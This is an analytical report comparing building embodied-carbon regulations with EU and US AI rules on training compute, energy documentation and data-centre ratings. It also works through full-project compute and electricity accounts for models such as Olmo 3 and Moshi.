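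A regulator cannot check a promise that a new house will stand for a century, and owners demolish sound buildings for many reasons. The European Commission treats the 50-year assessment period purely as a convention for comparing results. Durable materials still get some credit, because the assessor must add replacements for anything that wears out within the period.

### Which stages and buildings are exempt

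Denmark's main limit covers the making of materials (A1–A3), replacement (B4), energy in use (B6), and waste processing and disposal (C3–C4). Assessors must also calculate stage D, but it does not count towards the limit, so a designer cannot offset today's emissions with recycling that may happen in 50 years. Sweden's building agency, Boverket, has proposed a narrower limit that covers emissions only up to completion. Fastighetstidningen, a property magazine, calls this a middle option that disappointed leading industry companies. Such a limit avoids guesses about the distant future, but a builder could meet it with cheap components that need replacing early.

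Denmark puts energy and materials under one limit, so a designer can add insulation where it saves more carbon than its production emits. The parties to the Danish agreement wanted to prevent existing energy requirements from working against the new limits. They also ordered a thorough revision of the building regulations, because safety and health requirements would otherwise make the limits impossible to meet in practice.

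Exemptions are mostly practical. Denmark exempts hospitals, prisons, waterworks, power plants and some factories from the limit because they need a lot of material to serve their function, but their builders still have to calculate and document the emissions. It exempts unheated buildings under 50 square metres from both the limit and the documentation, reasoning that the paperwork would cost more than the climate benefit is worth. Temporary movable pavilions are also exempt from both. The parties expected the 2025 changes to raise the share of new building under the limit from about 57% to 68%. France began with homes, offices and schools and added hotels, shops, restaurants, healthcare and industrial buildings on 1 May 2026, according to *RE2020* (Deiana, 2026).

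Building rules often leave out some or all mechanical and electrical equipment. California requires assessments to cover foundations, structure, glazing, insulation and exterior finishes, but its reporting form lists mechanical, plumbing and electrical systems as optional. Denmark counts the straight lengths of pipes and cables but not the bends. The European framework requires assessments to include heating, cooling, ventilation and electrical systems, though countries may use default values for any of them.

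Its examples of electrical services include servers and data cabinets, but a country may limit energy in use to the building's own systems, such as heating and lighting. A data centre's certificate could therefore include the emissions from making its servers but leave out those from the electricity they use.

### Results and faults

The French rule has the clearest results so far. In a sample of projects, *RE2020 Cap sur 2028* (2026) finds that the carbon impact of new construction has fallen by 20%, without a surge in timber and other plant-based materials. Some of the fall may come from better data, because when a manufacturer publishes an EPD that replaces a cautious default, the calculated emissions go down although the building is the same. Materials are now the harder part of the rule, since the energy limits hardly constrain designers. The median project in the same sample was 9%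 below the cap on its need for heating, cooling and lighting in 2022, and 15% below it in 2025.

For Denmark, the 2024 agreement contains only a forecast. The parties expected the 2025 changes to cut emissions by 0.5 million tonnes a year, about 1% of the emissions from Danish consumption, and to cost building owners 913 million kroner, under 0.5% of the industry's turnover. They could not give a figure for the effect on Denmark's official national emissions, because many of the materials come from abroad and their emissions are not included in that total.

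California's product limits are weak because the state set them at 175% of existing benchmarks. StopWaste says that current industry practice can readily meet the concrete limits. The California Building Standards Commission's *Draft Express Terms* (2026), a July proposal, would lower the emissions limit for medium-strength concrete from 566 to 404 kg per cubic metre, which is still 125% of the original benchmark of about 323 kg.

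The 10% reduction has a different problem, because it depends on a reference building that the project's own team describes. Suppose a design and an accurate reference building both have 500 kg of embodied carbon per square metre. If the team's reference is 12% too high, at 560 kg, the design appears to save almost 11% and passes. The July proposal would add fixed budgets per square metre, which need no reference building, but designers could still choose the old method.

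Checking is also light. The project's designer signs the worksheet and promises to review any substitution of materials during construction. Local authorities can choose whether to require an inspection, and the same designer may carry it out. CALBO (2024), the association of California's building officials, records that the state added the worksheets during public consultation to make verification the designer's responsibility. The European rule is stricter in its wording, because the figure in the certificate must describe the building as built, not as designed. Its effect will depend on how countries check the certificates from 2028.

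Mistakes also widen the differences between assessors' results. Qualitel, a French housing-quality association, reports in a white paper that assessors enter data by hand from many poorly matched sources, which causes frequent errors and slows the work. Denmark's practice of leaving out screws and pipe bends loses little accuracy and gives assessors fewer chances to differ.

Governments have also delayed or withdrawn measures. The Dutch government had planned to tighten the limits for new homes and offices from 1 January 2025, according to a letter on its publications site, Officiële bekendmakingen. The change for offices came 18 months late. The change for homes will not go ahead for now, according to an explanatory note on the website of the upper house of parliament. In January 2025, US President Trump revoked the 2021 executive order behind the federal Buy Clean policy, under which agencies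 were to favour construction materials with lower embodied carbon. California's limits are based on state law and remain in force.

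## What AI rules require developers to measure

The European Union's AI Act and three American state laws use training compute to decide which AI models to regulate. Only the AI Act requires developers to document energy use. None of the four requires a figure for the emissions from making chips or building data centres. Other European rules require data-centre operators to report energy and water use, and from 2028 the EU buildings directive will cover the construction of large new data centres.

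An accountant who wanted the carbon emissions of one training run would find the following figures under each set of rules.

| Rule | Compute | Energy | Making the hardware | Building the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training total in FLOP | Training energy in megawatt-hours (MWh), if the developer can estimate it | Days of chip use, but no emissions | None |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Only whether a model passed 10²⁶ operations | None | None | None |
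| EU data-centre reporting | None for any model | Each site's energy, and its water | None | None |
| EU buildings directive, from 2028 | None | The building's energy use | Servers, if the assessor counts them as electrical services | Life-cycle emissions of a new building |

### Compute thresholds

The AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different kinds of task. Companies that place these models on the European market, called providers, must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk", must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Providers can contest this presumption,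 and the Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

The EU AI Act has no FLOP figure for when a model counts as general-purpose, so the European Commission set one in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or make images or video from text. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The figure is only indicative, and a model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

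The threshold in California, New York and Illinois is ten times the EU's figure for systemic risk. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations". The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change the developer makes to an earlier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same definition (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026), as does the bill text of Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*). A law firm's summary, Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, gives the same threshold for the signed Illinois act.

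A developer therefore has to know whether a model has passed 10²⁶ operations, but none of the three laws requires it to publish or file the total. The transparency reports include details such as the release date, languages and intended uses, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. New York also requires large developers to file a statement of their names, addresses, owners and contacts. The state's regulator may add reporting requirements, but only to promote safety and transparency. Illinois requires large developers to hire independent auditors every year to check whether they have followed the law's rules on managing and disclosing risk, which do not cover energy or hardware.

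### Which compute counts

The annex to the Commission's guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For a model without systemic risk, it is the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the provider must use a broader total, the cumulative compute, which generally includes all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities.

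| Activity | Counts towards 10²⁵ FLOP? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public | Yes, including discarded data |
| Generating synthetic training data that is public | No |
| Training an earlier model whose parameters go into the new one | Yes |
| Training an earlier model that serves only as a teacher | No |
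| Training helper models, such as those that score answers | No |
| Exploratory research and abandoned experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Synthetic data is training material generated by a model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the 10. Compute used to generate public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell that data from other public data. Compute used in abandoned experiments is also exempt because they improve a model only through what people learn from them.

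Whether the compute used to train an earlier model counts depends on how the developer uses that model. It counts if the developer starts training from the model's parameters or merges the model with others. In distillation, where a new model learns from the outputs of an older "teacher" model, the teacher's training compute does not count.

An invented example shows how much these rules leave out. Suppose a developer uses the following amounts of computation, in units of 10²⁴ FLOP: 7 for pretraining, 2 for generating private synthetic data, 1.5 for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 0.5 for safety tests and 20 for abandoned experiments. The chips have performed 31 units of work, but the EU total includes only the first three items. They add up to 10.5 units, or 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is just over the threshold but only about a third of the work. If the developer published the synthetic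 data, the total would apparently fall to 8.5 units, below the threshold, although the emissions would be the same.

Experts have disagreed with the Commission about where to draw this boundary. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommended leaving out all generation of reusable synthetic data. They reasoned that such data can train many models, and that an auditor would struggle to find it in a dataset or tell which model had produced it. They acknowledged that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

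The study and the guidelines also differ on combined models. If a developer builds one model from ten others, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest, giving a starting total of 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's rule adds the compute behind all the combined parameters, giving 10²⁶ FLOP. Both exclude abandoned experiments, which Erben and colleagues compare to earlier published research that helps developers but isn't counted towards any particular model.

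This boundary does not suit a carbon account because it could leave out most of the electricity used by a project like Moshi, where development took almost all the compute.

### Two ways to estimate FLOP

Developers can estimate training compute from the hardware they used or from the size of the model and its training data. The Commission accepts both. The hardware-based formula is the conversion from GPU-hours, with the chips' actual speed split into a peak rate and utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve:

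**FLOP = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation**

Utilisation is usually between 20% and 60% when developers train language models, because chips often wait for data or for earlier calculations to finish. In a hypothetical training run, a developer uses 2,000 chips for 40 days (3.456 million seconds) at 45% utilisation. Each chip has a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about that of Nvidia's H100. The total is 2,000 × 3.456 million × 10¹⁵ × 0.45, or about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

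The formula based on the model's parameters is:

**FLOP ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens**

A token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model needs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six per parameter. If the developer in the example trains a model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, the run takes about 6 × 50 billion × 10 trillion, or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

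When applying the parameter-based formula to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its parameters for each token, the developer should count only that part. The formula also slightly undercounts the computation for long texts. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

The hardware-based formula is less reliable when nobody has measured utilisation. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on H100 chips, and the Commission assumed 50% utilisation, which gives about 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP. At 20% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would give 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

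A provider's estimate must be accurate to within 30%, in the provider's best judgement. A model with a reported total of 9 × 10²⁴ could therefore have used up to 11.7 × 10²⁴, which is over the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared the two formulas for 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, which is more than this margin. They recommend requiring both estimates, so that regulators can investigate large differences, and reporting the harmonic mean, a type of average that leans towards the lower figure.

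If regulators use only one method, Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based one because it works for any training technique and reveals less about a model's design. However, it can't separate two jobs running on the same chip, and it doesn't cover work done on another company's machines, such as generating synthetic data that a developer buys.

The hardware-based method has another advantage for carbon accounting. To calculate FLOP, the developer in the example has to know that the run took 80,000 chip-days (2,000 chips for 40 days), and it needs the same figure to estimate electricity use and the run's share of embodied carbon. The parameter-based method provides no information about the chips.

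A FLOP total alone can't replace chip-days, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Halving the number of bits used to store each number typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, so an 8-bit run could have the same FLOP total as a 16-bit run but use the chips for about half as long.

### Training energy and who can see it

Annex XI of the AI Act, which *AI Act Documents* reproduces, requires providers to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Providers who do not know the energy use may estimate it from the compute used. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt under certain conditions, unless the model has systemic risk. The exemption could apply to a project like Olmo 3, whose developers published their energy use anyway.

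The *Model Documentation Form* sets out the details, at different levels for different readers. It is part of a code of practice that providers may follow to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules.

| Entry | AI Office | National authorities | Companies that build on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | FLOP, to the nearest power of ten | Nothing |
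| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days for each type of chip | A range, such as 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Training energy | MWh, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |
| Compute for a sample task after training | FLOP, to two significant figures | The same | Nothing |

The provider shares these entries only when the AI Office requests them, for itself or for a national authority. The request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what the authority strictly needs for its tasks under the Act. Officials must keep the entries confidential. A customer comparing two models therefore has no right to see how much energy either one took to train.

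A provider may write "N/A" for energy if a cloud company or chip maker has not supplied the information needed for an estimate, but it must then state what kind of information it lacks. This exception could apply often, since many developers rent their computers.

The Commission lists what to include when counting compute, but the form has no similar list for energy. Until the Commission adopts a measurement method, each provider describes its own. Suppose a final run uses 10,000 MWh at the computers, experiments use another 15,000, and the data centre's PUE is 1.2. A provider could defensibly report the energy used in training as 10,000 MWh for the final run alone, 12,000 if it includes cooling and other overheads, or 30,000 if it also includes the experiments.

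An official also cannot convert the figure into emissions, because the form has no field for the data centre's location or electricity supply. Using 12,000 MWh would emit about 4,000 tonnes of CO2 at the Olmo 3 cluster's rate of 0.332 kg per kWh, but 600 tonnes on a grid at 0.05 kg per kWh.

The form has no entry for the emissions from making chips, but chip-days would help an accountant estimate them. One of the form's sample entries is 400,000 days on Nvidia A100 chips. If a chip lasts four years, or 1,460 days, a run of that size uses up the equivalent of about 274 chips' working lives. Multiplying this by the embodied carbon of one chip gives the run's share of manufacturing emissions. Only the AI Office receives the chip-day figure, though, and it has no duty to make this calculation.

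### What data centres must report

In 2024 the European Union began collecting figures from data centres themselves. Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364 set up a European database and requires operators whose computers can draw at least 500 kW to report to it, according to the law firm Arthur Cox (2026). The reports cover energy and water use, renewable energy, waste heat and services to the electricity grid.

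On 21 September 2026 the Commission published a scheme that turns these reports into public ratings. The European Parliament and the Council had two months to scrutinise it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The July draft, described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), gives each site one grade from A to G for PUE and another for water usage effectiveness, the litres of water the site uses per kilowatt-hour consumed by its computers. The label also shows where the energy comes from, whether the operator supports new energy plants, and whether the site can adjust its demand to help the grid and is ready to supply waste heat to others. The European database is due to issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

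Grade A requires a PUE of 1.15 or less, and anything above 1.9 gets a G. The cluster that trained Olmo 3, with a PUE of 1.2, would get a B under the limits in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026), a March draft. The July draft kept the same limits. The Commission's *Establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), also from March, estimates the European average at 1.6. A site that went from 1.6 to 1.2 would use 25% less electricity if its computers used the same amount as before.

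The grades give little information about the computers. *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026), by the industry research company Uptime Intelligence, criticises the March draft for not addressing the efficiency of IT equipment. Suppose a site uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for its computers and 2 GWh for cooling and other overheads, for a PUE of 1.2. If the operator installs chips that do the same work with 7.5 GWh, and the overheads stay the same, total use falls from 12 GWh to 9.5 GWh. But the PUE rises to about 1.27, and the grade drops from B to C.

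None of the ratings covers materials. An operator that replaced its servers every three years would buy twice as many as one that replaced them every six, and both could get an A. The Commission must review the scheme by the end of 2028 and consider adding indicators for the performance of computer equipment. Those indicators still would not count the emissions from making the equipment.

The Commission is also considering minimum performance standards, with a public consultation open until 14 December 2026. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards* that the Commission plans to propose legislation in the second quarter of 2027.

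According to the March memorandum, the EU buildings directive also applies to buildings that house data centres, so its life-cycle disclosure rule will cover large new data centres. The disclosures will not cover existing data centres or show which models a site trains.

An official could not combine the data-centre and model reports to account for one training run, because data-centre operators report for a whole site, AI providers report for a model, and the Model Documentation Form has no field for the site. The European database also leaves out data centres outside Europe. If a company trains a model in Texas and sells it in Europe, it must document the model's training energy, but its data centre does not report to the database.

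### What the thresholds are for

A compute threshold reasonably leaves out concrete and chip factories, because it is meant to identify models that may be dangerous. Erben and colleagues cite a comparison of 231 language models in which those trained with more compute were generally better at predicting text. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, and outsiders can check the estimate against the size of a computer cluster. Training with more compute also costs more, so the strictest duties fall on companies that can afford them.

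Adding embodied carbon would make the threshold a worse indicator of a model's risk. If a company trained the same model in a new data centre and again in an old one with worn-out servers, the two runs could have very different embodied carbon, but the models would be equally risky. The exemption for abandoned experiments has a similar justification, since a failed run causes emissions but contributes no parameters to the released model.

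The threshold has two problems, both related to capability, that a carbon figure would not help with. The first is that developers can now improve a model a great deal after pretraining with little extra compute. In one case that Erben and colleagues examined, a training step using about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP raised a model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2, although the original training had used about 4 × 10²⁵. The second is that the number of models above the threshold is hard to predict. Erben and colleagues' projections for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to about 2,000 models, and they recommended raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶ so that regulators could concentrate on the most advanced.

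Export controls, by contrast, track hardware. The United States requires companies to obtain a licence before sending certain advanced AI chips to some countries, so exporters have to know a chip's performance, destination and buyer. Their purpose is to control who can use the chips, and the electricity and gases used to make them are irrelevant to that. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could also keep a database of large computer clusters and their owners to find undeclared training runs. An accountant could use such a database to count chips, but would still need to know the emissions from making each one.

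The comparison with buildings is stronger for rules that have an environmental purpose. The Commission says its data-centre scheme rates sustainability, but the scheme measures only how a site runs, as Europe's energy certificates did for buildings in 2002. *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists making chips and building data centres among the activities that use growing amounts of electricity, water and raw materials, but the AI Act duty it describes covers only energy. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes its own standard for measuring software emissions, criticises the Act for requiring energy figures but not carbon emissions.

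The argument for starting with energy is the same for AI as it was for buildings, namely that operation has caused most of the emissions. In both cases, the argument is weaker on low-carbon grids, where electricity use causes fewer emissions.

The Commission has consulted on how to measure AI's carbon footprint as well as its energy use, including the hardware details needed to do so, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. The results may lead to a label for AI models, but MLex's *AI model providers might face EU energy-efficiency labeling system* reports that the Commission lacks a legal basis for one under the AI Act.

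## Counting the compute and electricity of the whole project

An account of a training run starts with a list of every job that used chips, the chip-hours it took and the power the chips drew. Multiplying these gives most of the electricity, from which the accountant can later work out emissions. The list is longer than the one a developer needs for the AI Act, because the Act's compute total leaves out abandoned experiments and evaluations. It should contain:

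- generating and filtering training data, including data the developer discards
- pretraining
- later training stages, such as reinforcement learning, counting the chips that write answers as well as those that update the parameters
- experiments, from early trials of an idea to tests of the settings for the final run
- failed, interrupted and debugging runs
- evaluations during and after training
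- hours when machines reserved for the project stood idle

Developers who publish compute or electricity figures usually cover only the final run. Researchers have also paid little attention to dataset creation and the later training stages, according to *From Cradle to Cloud*. Morrison and colleagues, for Olmo 3, and López-Rauhut and colleagues, for Moshi, have counted most parts of the project, though neither team gives a figure for idle machines.

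### From chip-hours to electricity

For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues used this formula:

**electricity = chip-hours × average power per chip × 1.74 × PUE**

The chips' power was measured at intervals of less than a second. The factor of 1.74 covers the other equipment the chips need, such as ordinary processors, memory, fans and network switches. Multiplying it by the cluster's PUE of 1.2 gives a total of about 2.09 times the chips' own electricity.

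For example, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, the largest single run, took 1.05 million GPU-hours at an average of about 649 W, so the chips used 681 MWh. Multiplying by 1.74 gives 1,186 MWh for all the computing equipment, and multiplying that by 1.2 gives 1,423 MWh for the site.

The 1.74 is the weakest term. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, calculated it by multiplying 1.53, which accounts for the rest of the server, by 1.14, which accounts for equipment outside the server. Both numbers come from the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems at peak load, but the Olmo 3 cluster uses the older H100.

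Measurements on H100 servers suggest that the server part is about right for pretraining. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined readings from a server at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States with public benchmark results. Even demanding training jobs drew on average no more than 76% of the server's rated 10.2 kW, or about 7.8 kW. Eight chips at the 620 to 649 W each of Olmo 3's pretraining use about 5 kW, and multiplying by 1.53 gives 7.6 to 7.9 kW.

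A fixed factor is probably less accurate when the chips are waiting. During reinforcement learning, the chips that updated Olmo 3's parameters drew only 130 to 220 W each, but the power used by the server's memory and fans would not have fallen in proportion. The formula therefore probably underestimates the electricity used in that stage. The effect on the total is small, since those chips account for about 6% of the GPU-hours.

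### What Olmo 3 took

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Each has an "Instruct" version that answers directly and a "Think" version that writes out long reasoning first. The table divides the project's 4,251 tonnes of CO2e and 12.3 GWh of electricity by category.

| Category | Chip-hours | Electricity (MWh) | Tonnes of CO2e | Share of emissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
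| Final runs | 1.49 million | 1,947 | 647 | 15% |
| Development | 6.85 million | about 8,300 | 2,757 | 65% |
| Generating training data | 4.87 million (AMD half-chips) | about 2,030 | 675 | 16% |
| Embodied carbon of the chips | – | – | 172 | 4% |
| Total | 13.2 million | about 12,300 | 4,251 | 100% |

The electricity figures for development and data generation are the published emissions divided by the cluster's carbon intensity of 0.332 kg per kWh. The 172 tonnes of embodied carbon is the number of chip-hours multiplied by a flat 0.013 kg, which Morrison and colleagues describe as a rough approximation.

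The operational figure for data generation is the least certain. The developers generated the data on Frontier, a US government supercomputer in Tennessee. Each AMD chip there has two halves, called dies, which Morrison and colleagues count as separate GPUs drawing an average of 200 W each. Their 675 tonnes matches a calculation using that power and the overheads and carbon intensity of the cluster in Texas, so it does not reflect Frontier's own cooling or electricity supply.

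The headline numbers also cover different categories. Morrison and colleagues report that development took 82.2% of compute, or 6.85 million of 8.34 million GPU-hours. That percentage leaves out data generation on the AMD chips, but the 12.3 GWh and the 4,251 tonnes include it.

Counting only the final runs understates the later stages of training. Pretraining the larger model took 73% of the electricity used in the final runs, and all the training specific to the Think and Instruct versions took only 6%. The later stages took a much larger share over the whole project because the developers repeated them many times before settling on a method.

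| Stage | All GPU-hours (thousands) | Final runs (thousands) | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4,074 | 1,285 | 68.5% |
| Training on selected data, and choosing the mixture | 2,481 | 62 | 97.5% |
| Training on example answers | 300 | 21 | 92.9% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,413 | 115 | 91.8% |
| Total | 8,335 | 1,485 | 82.2% |

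The stage that trains on selected data took 4% of the GPU-hours in the final runs but 30% of those in the whole project, because the developers tried many recipes for mixing sources. Reinforcement learning took 8% of the GPU-hours in the final runs and 17% in the whole project.

Training reasoning models adds to a project's electricity use. The training specific to the 32-billion-parameter Think model used 98 MWh in its final runs, 17 times as much as the training specific to the Instruct model. The chips that generated practice answers used 87% of the 98 MWh. Those answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the developers needed new answers throughout reinforcement learning.

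### How much development other projects needed

The same group's earlier study, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (Morrison, Na and colleagues, 2025), covered models with up to 13 billion parameters. It found that development used 459 MWh and the final runs 913 MWh, so development used about half as much electricity as the final runs, or a third of the total. The Olmo 3 paper restates this as 50% of total compute, which makes the rise to 82.2% look smaller than it was. Measured in GPU-hours, as the newer figure is, the earlier share was about 41%.

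The growth in emissions looks larger than it was. Morrison and colleagues compare Olmo 3's 4,251 tonnes with 493 tonnes for the earlier models and call the increase roughly eightfold. But in 2025 they left out the factor of 1.74 that they applied to Olmo 3, counting only the chips' electricity and the PUE. On the same basis, Olmo 3 would come to about 2,500 tonnes, or five times the earlier total.

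Moshi is at the other extreme. López-Rauhut and colleagues found that less than 4% of its roughly 3 million GPU-hours went to the final runs. Designing and tuning the model took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablation studies and safety analyses 11%. An ablation study removes or changes one part of a model to see what that part contributes. The ablations and safety analyses, mostly done after the final model was finished, used about three times as much compute as training it.

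In small projects, training the best model can account for an even smaller share of the energy. *Investigating the Performance and Energy Costs of Replicating Band-Split RNN* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce a published model that separates the voices and instruments in a recording. The project used 24.2 MWh, more than 53 times the energy needed to train its best model. Some of the excess came from the researchers' programming errors, and some from trial and error that the original code would have made unnecessary.

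The evidence for commercial developers is financial. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI article, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' spending on research and development compute went to final runs. The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed this spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of their final runs by dividing each model's FLOP by the speed its chips probably achieved, then multiplying the resulting chip-hours by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They matched the spending to models released about three months later, since a company pays for development before it releases the model. The estimate for the third company, OpenAI, comes from earlier work, which put its 2024 spending on research compute at $5 billion and the final runs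 at about $500 million.

| Project or company | Unit | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier OLMo models | Electricity | 67% |
| Earlier OLMo models | GPU-hours | 59% |
| Olmo 3, without data generation | GPU-hours | 18% |
| Olmo 3, with data generation | Electricity | 16% |
| Moshi | GPU-hours | under 4% |
| MiniMax | Dollars | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | Dollars | 12.3% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Dollars | 9.6% |

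The company figures are uncertain. One video model, Hailuo 02, makes up about 40% of MiniMax's estimated final training and could have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. If Denain and Wu leave out the whole Hailuo family, final training falls to about 12% of MiniMax's research spending. That is a lower bound, because the spending total still includes the work on Hailuo. Z.ai's disclosed spending appears to cover only computing services it bought from others. If it also used its own machines for research, the true share for its final runs is lower than 12.3%.

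The final runs' share of electricity is probably somewhat higher than their share of spending. An idle chip costs as much to rent as a working one but uses less electricity, and research jobs leave chips idle more often. The difference was slight in Olmo 3, where development used 82.2% of GPU-hours and 80.9% of the chips' energy.

### Why the shares differ

Much of the difference between Moshi and the language models comes from Moshi's novelty. One of its modules is an ordinary text model, and the final run took 15.5% of that module's compute. The main speech model had few precedents, and its final run took 3.9% of the compute in pretraining and a smaller share in the later stages. Developers of text models can test an idea on a small model and use established formulas to predict how it will work on a large one, but Kyutai's researchers had to do more of their testing at full size.

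Having more stages to tune also raises the development share. The earlier OLMo project consisted mostly of pretraining, while Olmo 3 had at least six stages to tune, and every one after pretraining had a development share above 91%. A very large final run lowers the share because it outweighs the experiments before it, which is probably why pretraining had the lowest development share.

Some of the variation comes only from differences in what each account includes. Kyutai was a new laboratory, so the Moshi logs begin near the start of its research. An established laboratory starts with methods it tested for earlier models, and a project account normally leaves out that work. Company accounts include everything in a period, including basic research for future models. The developers of BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, attributed 31% of compute to the final model, but López-Rauhut and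 colleagues point out that this covers only work on the cluster used to train the final model.

For these reasons an accountant cannot apply one project's multiplier to another. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed, based on a handful of older models, that total development compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. The multiplier is 5.6 for Olmo 3, even without data generation, and more than 25 for Moshi.

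Counting the runs is less work than it may appear. In the Moshi logs, not including the text model, 13% of the runs used 89% of the compute, and almost all of the large runs took more than a GPU-month. Recording every run above that size and estimating the rest from a sample would have captured most of the total. Morrison and colleagues recommend that developers who cannot do this at least publish their own multiplier.

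### Errors that change the total

Many estimates multiply chip-hours by the manufacturer's listed maximum power. Newkirk and colleagues found that estimates based on rated power were off by 27% to 37% for H100 servers. Their own model, which predicts a server's power from the number of calculations it performs, was off by about 11%.

For the chips alone, the error from using rated power depends on the training stage. An H100 is rated at a maximum of 700 W. In Olmo 3's pretraining, the chips averaged 620 to 649 W, so using the rating would have overstated their electricity use by only 8% to 13%. When the developers trained on pairs of better and worse answers, the chips averaged 272 to 361 W, about half the rating or less. The chips that updated the 32-billion-parameter Think model during reinforcement learning used 12 MWh with overheads, while an estimate from the rating would have been 40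 MWh.

Measuring a chip's average power requires frequent readings over the whole run, because a few spot readings could miss large changes. In 2025, Morrison and colleagues found that a chip's power fell from over 600 W to just over 100 W each time the program saved a copy of the model.

For Moshi, López-Rauhut and colleagues assumed that the chips drew 95% of their maximum power throughout. They acknowledge that this may overstate the electricity used in early experiments and debugging, before researchers had tuned their programs. Any overstatement could affect much of the total, because development used most of Moshi's compute.

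Leaving out the rest of the server has the opposite effect and makes the estimate too low. With a factor of 1.74, a developer who measures the chips accurately and adjusts only for PUE would miss more than 40% of the site's electricity. An estimate that uses rated chip power and omits server overhead can be close to the right figure because the two errors partly cancel, which makes it hard to correct later.

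Idle servers are easy to miss because they don't appear in job logs. Suppose a developer reserves 1,000 servers for 100 days, and they run jobs for 70% of the time at 7.7 kW each and stand idle for the rest at 2 kW (invented figures). The jobs use about 12,900 MWh, and the idle hours add 1,440 MWh, or 11%. Nobody else can use the servers while they are reserved, so the idle hours belong in the developer's account. López-Rauhut and colleagues left idle servers out on the assumption that the cloud company gave them to other customers. They also lacked the data to count extra servers that Kyutai rented for three months. BLOOM's developers did count idle power.

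Adding up the footprints of related models can also count the same work twice. Olmo 3's larger Think and Instruct models start from the same base model, which took 1,515 MWh to train. A footprint for each model would reasonably include the base, giving 1,613 MWh for Think and 1,520 MWh for Instruct. These add up to 3,133 MWh, but the developers used only 1,619 MWh because they trained the base once.

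Leaving out everything except the final run is a larger error than any of these. For Olmo 3, an accurate report on the final runs would cover 647 of the 4,251 tonnes. The reports on Meta's Llama models count only the final runs, and they assume that the chips drew their full rated power. If Llama's development resembled Olmo 3's, this overstatement of power is small compared with the development work the reports leave out.

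### Estimates for the largest runs

Companies that keep their models private seldom publish energy figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. Epoch AI estimates that the final training of Grok 4, which xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025, used 310 GWh. That is about 160 times the electricity used in Olmo 3's final runs.

| Step | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 246 million on H100s | What is known about Grok 3, and assumptions about how far xAI scaled up |
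| Maximum power per chip | 700 W | Manufacturer's rating |
| Other computing equipment | × 2.03 | Assumption |
| Cooling and power losses | × 1.2 | Assumed PUE |
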